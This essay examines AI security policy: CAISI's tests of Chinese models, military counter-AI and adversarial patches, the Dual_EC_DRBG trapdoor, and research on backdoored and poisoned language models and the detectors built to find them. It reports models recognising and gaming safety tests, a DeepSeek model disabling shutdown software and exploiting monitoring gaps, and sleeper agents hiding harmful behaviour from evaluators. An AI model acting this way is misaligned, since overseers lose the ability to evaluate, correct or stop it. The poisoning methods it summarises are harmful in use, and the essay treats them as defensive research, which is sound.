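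Outsiders can repeat some of the work. The Chinese models' weights are public, as is the exploit test, and NIST has released its improvements to AgentDojo, a set of tests for hijacking. CAISI keeps other tests private, including its current hijacking benchmark and its harmful questions, with good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. As a result, readers have to trust CAISI on the security findings, which are the most likely to deter customers.

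Two independent estimates of how far Chinese models lag in capability are fairly close to CAISI's. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

All failure rates may also become less reliable as models learn to recognise tests, because a model that behaves better when it detects a likely test will look safer than it is. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models are now nearly as good as American ones at recognising tests. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

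### Warning or sales pitch?

Critics can quote Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said in the first DeepSeek announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American business, runs CAISI, and manages the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* predicted that the administration would add Chinese companies to the list to protect investment in American models.

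Congress has made similar use of CAISI's work. In November 2026 two House committees published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the situation with that of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The report cites the finding on GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The aim is also clear from the title of the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

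Some Chinese commentators regard this whole literature as lobbying. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published a translation of an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, with a preface arguing that such claims ultimately serve to persuade the US government to suppress China. The preface criticizes the think tank rather than CAISI, but the think tank's report recommends that the Commerce Department assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours of release, including for jailbreaks and hijacking.

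A political motive does not make the measurements wrong, though. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models: V4 Pro's lower price, GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and Kimi K2 Thinking's mild censorship in English. The later reports contain nothing like Lutnick's remarks. And if agents built on Chinese models are easier to hijack, the companies that use them need to know. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests, a position that requires test results to act on.

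### What each motive would require

If CAISI mainly wants to protect American users, its hijacking tests are the most valuable part of its work. The 2025 announcement includes a warning, but CAISI could do more for those users by adding practical advice, such as which filters to install or which permissions to withhold from an agent.

Discouraging adoption is a different aim, and it protects people only from weaknesses that hurt the model's own users, not from attackers who use the model. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Avoiding DeepSeek themselves would not have made the banks safer. Discouraging American companies from using GLM-5.3 would likewise not stop criminals from downloading it.

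Publication could also shame a rival into improving. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in its earlier ones, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. GLM-5.2 also did better than the older Chinese models that CAISI had tested. But no evidence connects either improvement to American pressure, and both companies have customers who want safe products.

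The AsiaOne story also shows that Chinese testers publish unflattering results about Chinese models. A closer parallel to CAISI's work would be a Chinese government report on how often American models fail. American developers would probably suspect its motives, as DeepSeek may suspect Lutnick's, but they should still check the results.

### Was DeepSeek told first?

It is unclear whether DeepSeek knew about the findings before the public did. The 2025 announcement doesn't mention any warning to the company. The GLM-5.2 report lists only CAISI's own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources, and mentions no contact with Z.ai. CAISI may have contacted either company without saying so, but neither document describes anything like its quick warning to OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

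A failure rate is much less useful to a developer than a flaw it can reproduce. An engineer who reads that a model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests knows that something is wrong, but not which wording worked or whether a fix has stopped it. Leaving out the details did little harm here, because CAISI used a common technique that DeepSeek could try for itself. The NSA also gave up very little when CAISI published the result, because the method was already public.

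Private disclosure would have been less effective than it was with OpenAI anyway, because DeepSeek can't recall the copies that companies have already downloaded. Those companies have to add their own protections or switch models, and a public report reaches them directly. CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot could still change every copy until it released the weights, though four days is not long to build safeguards.

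The new attacks that CAISI's software developed against GLM-5.2 are a harder case. CAISI published how well they worked, but not the attacks themselves. Any that succeeded and were unknown to Z.ai would probably count as zero-days under the VEP charter, and the Commerce Department has a seat on the board that would review them. Keeping the attacks private makes CAISI's test harder to cheat, but it also leaves American companies that run GLM-5.2 open to attacks the government has already found.

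## How do militaries study ways to deceive an adversary's AI?

CAISI can download the Chinese models it tests, and it publishes how often they fail. Armed forces rarely get a copy of the models inside an enemy's drones, satellites and command posts, and they want to cause failures rather than warn anyone about them. Counter-AI is military or intelligence work to deceive, degrade or disable an adversary's AI. The United States has published a lot of research on protecting its own systems from such attacks, but very little on how well the attacks work in the field.

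### Points of attack

A typical military system collects sensor data, runs it through a trained model, and either acts on the result or shows it to an officer. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with such a system.

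The sensor is the most accessible point of attack. An army can set out decoy guns or coat a truck so that its heat signature resembles another vehicle's. It can also use an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to confuse a model. DARPA's Matt Turek described a sticker that might make a model mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

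Corrupting the training data takes longer. If a country knows that enemy aircraft photograph its exercises, it could put false markings on the vehicles it uses in them. The enemy would then train its model on misleading pictures and face vehicles with different markings in a war. Lohn points out that an attacker might also alter the public data that many developers start from, which doesn't require access to a military network.

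Someone with access to the model could plant a backdoor. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their uniforms, but classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. A thief could also copy the model from the company that designed the drone and search the copy for existing weaknesses.

Deception also targets the people who rely on the AI's output. If decoys cause enough false alarms, officers may start to ignore correct warnings. Officers who trust the system too much may instead fire at whatever it recommends.

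Counter-AI overlaps with older forms of deception and jamming, and DARPA separates them by their effect. Jamming is ordinary electronic warfare if it cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but it is an attack on AI if it corrupts the drone's sensor data so that its model steers the wrong way. Camouflage is harder to classify because a net that hides a tank from a person may also hide it from a model.

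### Public research on defence

In February 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), its first large programme in this field (DARPA, 2019). Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and GARD was meant to find ones that would stop whole categories. It was due to end in fiscal 2024, when the Pentagon requested $10 million for it. Turek said the programme had produced state-of-the-art defences, some of which had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. His claim warrants some caution, because attackers who adapt have beaten many published defences.

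Much of GARD's work is open to anyone. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual test platform called Armory, a software toolbox, training materials, and a dataset for studying how well adversarial patches work in the real world. Armory lets researchers test their defences against known attacks (DARPA, 2021), and because it is public, foreign militaries can study those attacks too.

Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said the programme had found that hackers could pay $60 to put data on the internet that would override a language model, according to The Washington Times (2024). When the newspaper asked whether DARPA wanted AI tricks of its own, a spokesperson did not rule it out, replying that building defences requires an understanding of how tools can be broken.

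From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a separate programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models, because agencies often acquire a model without seeing how its developer trained it. Research teams built detectors, and testers ran them on mixtures of clean and backdoored models. The tests began with image recognition and later covered language, game-playing agents and malware detection.

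*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful.

The detectors could do very well under test conditions and much worse outside them. In a 2024 round on language models, where the triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. A similar test on question-answering models found only a small drop, but an attacker who can accept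 a trigger that sometimes fails may still get one that is harder to find. NIST, which ran the public scoreboard, warns that a score applies only to the dataset used and does not measure a detector's general quality.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. The programme also did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, though today's leading language models are much larger.

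### SABER and the limits of publication

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military systems under realistic conditions. The team will test American ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists US Cyber Command and the NSA among SABER's partners.

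The 24-month plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, they try to make an autonomous drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The team's score is

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. DARPA wants *R* to rise 40 percent above its starting value by the end of each exercise.

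Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so *P* is 0.5, and the time and cost terms, *T* and *C*, are also 0.5. With equal weights, *R* is 2. If the team halves the time and cost, *R* rises to 3, although the vehicle goes no slower. A better score could therefore mean that attacks take less time and cost less, without doing more damage.

SABER's plan, its metrics and some of its contracts are public, but the programme is classified Secret. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), researchers need the agency's approval before they publish anything, and participants in the exercises need a security clearance. DARPA expected to start in November 2025. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026)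 reported a $3.9 million contract, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract for physical attacks and field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public.

### Chinese writing on counter-AI

Chinese military writers have discussed deceiving machines for several years. An article in the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), listed weakness against poisoned data among the risks of military AI. Another article in PLA Daily (2021) described how, before the Normandy landings, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy and dropped twice as many bombs on Calais. This helped hide the landing site from German commanders. The article predicted that such deception would spread from people to machines.

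By 2025 these ideas had become a more definite plan. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a May 2025 PLA Daily article that recommended attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Attacks on data include false signals and coatings that make one vehicle look like another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak points. Attacks on computing power use missiles, hacking, or so much electronic noise that the enemy's computers waste their capacity on it.

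In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its training drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. PLA Daily has warned commanders against depending too much on AI, and recommended war games in which they practise overruling its bad advice. Chinese companies sell decoys such as inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

Newspaper articles and sales catalogues are better evidence of interest than of ability. They can also blur the difference between attacking an opponent's AI and using AI as a weapon. Many of the Chinese projects that Breaking Defense (2021) described as aimed at American forces, such as radar jamming that adapts to its target, use AI as a weapon.

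Publications from Taiwan and the United States recommend deceiving China's own AI. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, warns that Chinese decision systems could work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces, and recommends countering them with polluted data and decoys. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises the United States to invest in deceiving Chinese surveillance.

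### Evidence from war

Bastian's examples of AI-enabled drones and gun turrets come from reporting on the war in Ukraine, where, according to Defense One, deception has become newly important because sensors cover so much of the battlefield. Jamming also gives armies a reason to use more AI, since a drone that can finish its mission alone does not need a radio link to its pilot.

Deception of the AI itself is much harder to prove. A missile that hits a wooden gun proves that the decoy worked, but a pilot watching a video feed might have chosen the target without a model's help. To show that AI was deceived, investigators would need to know that a model identified the target, what it output, and preferably how it responded to real guns in similar conditions. Armies have little reason to release such records. In March 2025, three years into Russia's full-scale invasion, Bastian's briefing stated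 that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings.

In a training exercise at China's Zhurihe training ground, the defending side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units, according to Defense One. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting led them to fire at the decoys. Firing exposed the attackers' positions, and they lost more than half their firing units. This explanation came from the winning commander, and the account does not separate the AI's mistakes from those of the officers using it, who might have fallen for the same decoys without AI.

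### From the laboratory to the field

Most demonstrations of attacks on AI give the attacker advantages that an enemy would lack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers usually control the data completely and can see inside the model. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022) describes Chinese research that made a model misidentify tanks by altering radar images after the radar had produced them. An army in the field would have to change the tank itself or break into the system that carries the images.

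Chen, who works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, also simulated an air attack on an airfield. Without deception, the attackers found the target in one second, destroyed it in about six minutes and lost no aircraft. When adversarial patterns covered the target, the search took 358 seconds. The reconnaissance aircraft had to fly within about three nautical miles to identify the airfield, and the defenders shot it down. The attackers lost four aircraft in all and gave up after about 31 minutes.

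These results show what could happen if the deception worked, but not whether it would. Chen lowered the aircraft's ability to recognise the target from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, instead of testing a pattern against a real recognition model. The simulation does illustrate that a deception can succeed without hiding the target completely, since here it only had to force the aircraft closer.

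In the field, an attacker may not know which model the enemy uses. An attack built for one model sometimes works on another, but not reliably. SABER will therefore vary how much its red team knows about the target model, from almost nothing to full access. Some evidence does favor attackers. Chen cites a 2019 project involving the US Army Research Laboratory, where stickers on vehicles defeated commonly used detectors in both urban and forest settings.

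Light, weather and viewing angle also matter. A pattern that works at noon may fail at dusk or under a layer of mud. Bastian notes that ground vehicles tend to follow predictable paths, which helps an attacker decide where to place a patch. A drone can approach from any direction, so a pattern meant to fool it has to work from many angles.

Deception is harder still when a drone has several sensors. Suppose a pattern hides a truck from the drone's camera 80 percent of the time and a coating hides it from the heat sensor 50 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the truck escapes both sensors 40 percent of the time. If the drone takes three independent looks, the truck escapes all of them only about 6 percent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because the same pattern in the same light will often produce the same mistake.

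A person may catch what the sensors miss. If the model labels one vehicle in a column of tanks a school bus, an officer has good reason to doubt the label. But armies adopt AI partly to make decisions faster, and an officer with a few seconds for each target can't check much. He also can't correct a mistake he never sees, such as a truck the model left out of its report.

### Brittle, or cheap and deniable?

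Relying on counter-AI is risky because it can easily stop working. The enemy may retrain its model, add a sensor or replace the drone, often without the attacker knowing. Using the attack also reveals it, much as the NSA may have lost tools by using them. Once an enemy has photographed a strange pattern on a few trucks, it can add the photographs to its training data. A commander who sends trucks into the open because a pattern worked last month could lose them all.

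That is a good reason not to depend on such an attack, but one may still be worth trying. Paint costs little compared with a missile, and if the pattern fails, the truck is often no worse off than without it. A University of Maryland team, helped by Facebook's AI researchers, put a pattern on a sweater that hid its wearer from object detectors. GARD's $60 figure suggests that tampering with training data can be cheap too, but it was for language models that learn from the internet, and reaching the private images that train a military model would probably cost far more.

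Deniability varies even more between attacks. A patch on a tank offers none, because it obviously belongs to the army that owns the tank, but that hardly matters in open war. Poisoned data is easier to deny. In Reese and colleagues' tests, natural trojans looked enough like planted ones to cause false alarms, so a country whose model fails may not know whether anyone attacked it. This makes poisoning most attractive before a war, when a state has more to lose from being caught.

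### Who needs to know about the weakness?

A weakness in a model that only an enemy's forces use has almost no defensive equity, since no American or ally relies on the model. But researchers will seldom be able to show that a weakness is limited to the enemy's model, because they usually can't get the enemy's system and have to work on a substitute. SABER's red team develops its attacks on American vehicles and drones, so every attack that succeeds there exposes a weakness in an American system. DARPA's FAQ confirms that the programme also covers ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones. DARPA prefers "generic" attacks that work on many systems, and these may well work against American forces too.

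The government can protect its own forces without alerting the enemy by secretly telling the American contractor about a weakness, whereas a Windows patch reaches everyone. Someone still has to make the repair, and improving the tested systems is outside SABER's scope, though DARPA promises to share feedback with the teams that supply them. The intended users of SABER's work include Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations, and the Pentagon's testing office, which could push for repairs before a system enters service.

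Civilian products are harder to protect without revealing the weakness. If a pattern hides people from a military drone because it exploits something common to many object detectors, it may also hide them from a driverless car. Warning every carmaker would probably alert foreign militaries as well. Deception can also endanger civilians near the fighting. If one army makes its tanks look like school buses to the other's AI, the other army may start to distrust that label and fire on real buses.

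## Could a state plant weaknesses in AI models or standards, as with Dual_EC_DRBG?

The VEP charter states that the government "has not created these vulnerabilities". It covers flaws that agencies find or buy, but does not clearly cover flaws that they plant. If the NSA persuaded a company to adopt a secretly weak design, the agency would not have "newly discovered" the flaw. If the company knew about the weakness, the flaw would fall outside the process anyway. Classified rules may govern such operations, but the published charter does not require an agency to consult other departments before planting a weakness.

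The NSA has probably planted a weakness in a cryptographic standard before. In June 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random-number generator that the NSA had supplied. Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess, and a generator stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of such numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the encryption keys.

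### The trapdoor

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, so one can multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. Multiplying is easy, but nobody has a practical way to recover the number from the result.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its internal state. If *x*( ) means the first coordinate of a point, each round computes

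output = *x*(*s*Q)

next state = *x*(*s*P)

Suppose someone knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. From the output and the curve's equation he can recover the point *s*Q, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference. He then multiplies by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The first coordinate of *s*P is the next state, so he can compute every later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

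The same algebra works with ordinary numbers on a clock with 101 hours. Let Q be 7 and *d* be 5, so P is 35. If *s* is 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84, and the next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which is 16 on this clock. Someone who knows *d* and sees only the output can multiply 84 by 5 and also get 16. Anyone could find *d* on the clock by simple arithmetic, but on the curve only the person who created the points is likely to know it.

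*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes a test of this attack on real encryption software. The official *d* is not public, so the researchers substituted their own points, for which they knew the corresponding number. With 16 processors, they broke a connection that used one RSA Security product in less than three seconds. The hardest case they tried with Microsoft's software took about three hours.

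### From the first questions to the withdrawal

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". That private key opens the backdoor. Johnson added that one could generate Q another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

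NIST standardised the generator anyway. The agency let users create their own points but recommended against it, and a product needed the official points to get government certification. NIST had other reasons to hesitate, since Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and academics had shown in spring 2006 that its output was not properly random.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained how someone who knew *d* could predict the generator's output. They presented this as a possible backdoor but did not claim that anyone knew *d*. Schneier advised people not to use the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the "secret numbers", and kept the standard.

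In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. By that time, dozens of commercial products included Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in one of them.

### What is proved about intent

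A working *d* provably exists, and the tests prove that anyone who had it could break real connections. The emails show that the NSA controlled where Q came from and discouraged a safer way of choosing it. According to Kelsey, the agency said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

The emails, the press's account of the memos and the reported payment strongly suggest that the NSA meant to plant a backdoor, but they do not prove it. Richard George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate at the time, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly. That is hard to reconcile with the NSA reportedly paying a company to make the generator the default for its customers.

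There is less evidence about what happened afterwards, and no public document proves that the agency kept *d* or decrypted anything with it. A March 2007 revision made the backdoor work in cases where it had previously failed, which looks suspicious. The revision's official purpose was to limit the damage if someone stole the generator's internal state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have achieved this without repairing the backdoor.

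### Juniper and the replaced lock

Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual EC in its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. It chose its own Q and said that the generator's output only fed a second generator, so outsiders would never see it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that neither precaution was reliable. A programming error skipped the second generator, and Juniper has never shown how it made its Q.

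The same 2008 release also lengthened a random value that the devices send openly from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the 26 or so bytes an attacker needs for the calculation to be practical. Juniper's own engineers apparently made these changes, and the company has refused to explain why.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. Whoever knew the *d* for the new Q could then read the traffic, and anyone who had known the old *d* no longer could. Juniper shipped the altered software to customers, including the US government, for more than three years before announcing the discovery in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues do not name the intruder. Testing the output would not have exposed the change, because without *d* the numbers from the two versions look equally random. Juniper's initial fix was to restore its old Q.

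This failure of a NOBUS capability differs from those in the EternalBlue case. The intruder only had to change a constant, because the rest of the backdoor was already in place. There was no need to steal a secret key or discover a flaw that someone else was keeping secret. Annex B of the charter includes the question of how likely others are to discover or acquire knowledge of a flaw, and an official could answer it correctly for Dual EC and still miss this danger.

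### Planting behaviour in a model

Training can put a backdoor in an AI model, without a special constant like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2024, with language models they called sleeper agents. These models behaved helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when the context changed, for instance when their instructions mentioned a different year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, although *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which more specialised training removed more of it.

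Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider would have to slip poisoned documents into the training data. Researchers used to assume that this would take a fixed share of the data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

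For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1 percent, which for this model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it easily during training, but it does little harm. They also poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then made the model comply with those requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. The results may not hold for today's leading models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the backdoors, so an attacker who poisons data early can't be sure that the effect will last.

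Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that testing each batch of data before using it can miss poisoned data, because some poisoned data has almost no effect until it is mixed with clean data. In one experiment, a model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a small model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the small model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

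Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the same task with the same name, so nothing in them ties the behaviour to the name rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name provide that contrast. Unrelated clean data had no such effect in this experiment.

The effect also appeared with misbehaviour, not only with harmless behaviour such as using German. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that more or less invited the cheating. When the model later received that instruction, 6.7 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7 percent. The models were small and the researchers built the data themselves, so it is unclear how much the effect matters in a large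 commercial training run. But it does mean that a government could not certify a supplier's data as safe by testing it separately from the data a developer will mix it with.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Some backdoors in AI models are as hard to detect as a good cipher is to break. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank could test the model as much as it liked without finding anything wrong.

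Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first works for any classifier, but only against an inspector who is limited to submitting inputs and seeing outputs. It uses a digital signature, so someone who has watched the company use the backdoor still can't make a new altered application. The proof of the second covers only two simple kinds of model, but the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the training data and every parameter, because the company tampers only with the random numbers that start the training.

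Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to some networks with many layers. The honest and backdoored versions are so similar that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can do better than its holder. Their proof does not apply to ordinary language models because the networks must meet strict conditions, including a first layer of random numbers that training never changes.

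How well a backdoor can be hidden depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only by choosing which training examples get the malicious response. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender who has the model and as many examples as the attacker used can learn that rule in the same way, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

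Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's model separated triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender recovered the rule with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule resembled a cipher, neither did better than guessing.

So a state that can only poison public data can't plant a backdoor as well protected as Dual EC's was by the secret number *d*. A state that controls the developer might, since it could write the backdoor into the parameters or tamper with the randomness. In Kaneko's argument, the defender has to collect enough examples of the trigger, which is hard if the attacker uses it rarely.

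### How well detection works

Inspectors can find many simple backdoors in small models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner on two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, which testers can extract, and they show unusual internal patterns when the trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking large numbers of open-weight models.

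According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time. At that false-alarm rate, scanning a thousand clean models would produce about 200 false alarms to investigate.

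Another method, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, monitors a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, and was nearly perfectly accurate in controlled tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that found phrases close in meaning to a sleeper agent's trigger without activating the backdoor. Those phrases would give an investigator a good lead, though not the trigger itself.

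All these tests are limited because researchers planted the backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues point out that detectors score well on standard benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they can find backdoors in the wild. IARPA's TrojAI programme had the same problem when it tried its detectors on less reliable triggers. An intelligence service would presumably test its backdoor against the published scanners before using it.

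### Who could plant, prove or take over a backdoor

| | Dual EC | Poisoned training data | Backdoor built in by the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could plant it | Whoever chose P and Q | Anyone who can get enough documents into the data | The developer, or someone who controls the training |
| Who could prove it is there | Any expert could show that a key must exist | An inspector with the model and enough triggers | Possibly nobody without the key |
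| Who else could take it over | Someone who replaces Q | Someone who learns the trigger or finds a similar one | Someone who steals the key |

Far more people could poison training data than could have carried out the Dual EC operation. The NSA needed years of work with standards committees and, reportedly, a payment to a company, whereas one person could publish 250 web pages. But the NSA knew exactly what its design would do. Someone who poisons web pages can't choose which developers collect them, and may never learn whether the backdoor survived the rest of training.

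Deliberate sabotage would be harder to prove in a model. Shumow and Ferguson could point to a single unexplained constant, Q, and show from the published standard what its author could do with it. A model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so it has no equivalent of Q. An inspector who found a trigger still would not know whether anyone had planted it, or who. In the Dual EC case, the best evidence of intent came from emails and leaked memos rather than from the mathematics, and investigators of a suspicious model would probably need the same kind of evidence.

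The risk that someone else takes over a backdoor depends on how the attacker planted it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested, so a stranger could find one by accident. But some of the models that Souly and colleagues tested ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. A target who keeps records could still copy even a precise trigger, as Buckeye probably copied the NSA's tools. The signature method that Goldwasser and colleagues describe would prevent such copying.

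An intruder like Juniper's would have less need of an existing backdoor in an AI model. Checkoway and colleagues observe that adding a backdoor to ordinary software from scratch usually takes extensive changes that someone may notice, whereas Dual EC reduced the job to changing a constant. Someone who can alter a model's parameters can train in a new backdoor, and the change would not stand out because every legitimate update also changes the parameters.

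### Influence over AI standards

Dual EC got into the standards partly because reviewers deferred to the NSA's expertise. Kelsey wrote in a draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from several people, including "one of the NSA guys". None of the workshop documents named the agency as the designer. At the International Organization for Standardization, the United States objected to an almost finished text in 2003 and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. Two years later, the organisation published a standard containing the algorithm.

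AI standards writers could be open to the same kind of influence. NIST, which published Dual EC, also houses CAISI, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. These arrangements are not evidence of tampering, but outsiders can't check classified tests the way Shumow and Ferguson checked a published generator.

A direct copy of the Dual EC backdoor would be difficult because a standard for testing or documenting AI models doesn't normally contain a constant that could hide a key. The nearest equivalent would be a rule about the randomness used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could guard against the backdoors they describe by supplying the random numbers or having several independent parties generate them together. If a standard instead required everyone to use one agency's numbers, that agency would be in the position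 the NSA had with Q. A standard could also require a particular base model or safety filter, which would spread anything hidden in it. Certification had a similar effect with Dual EC because it kept companies using the official points.

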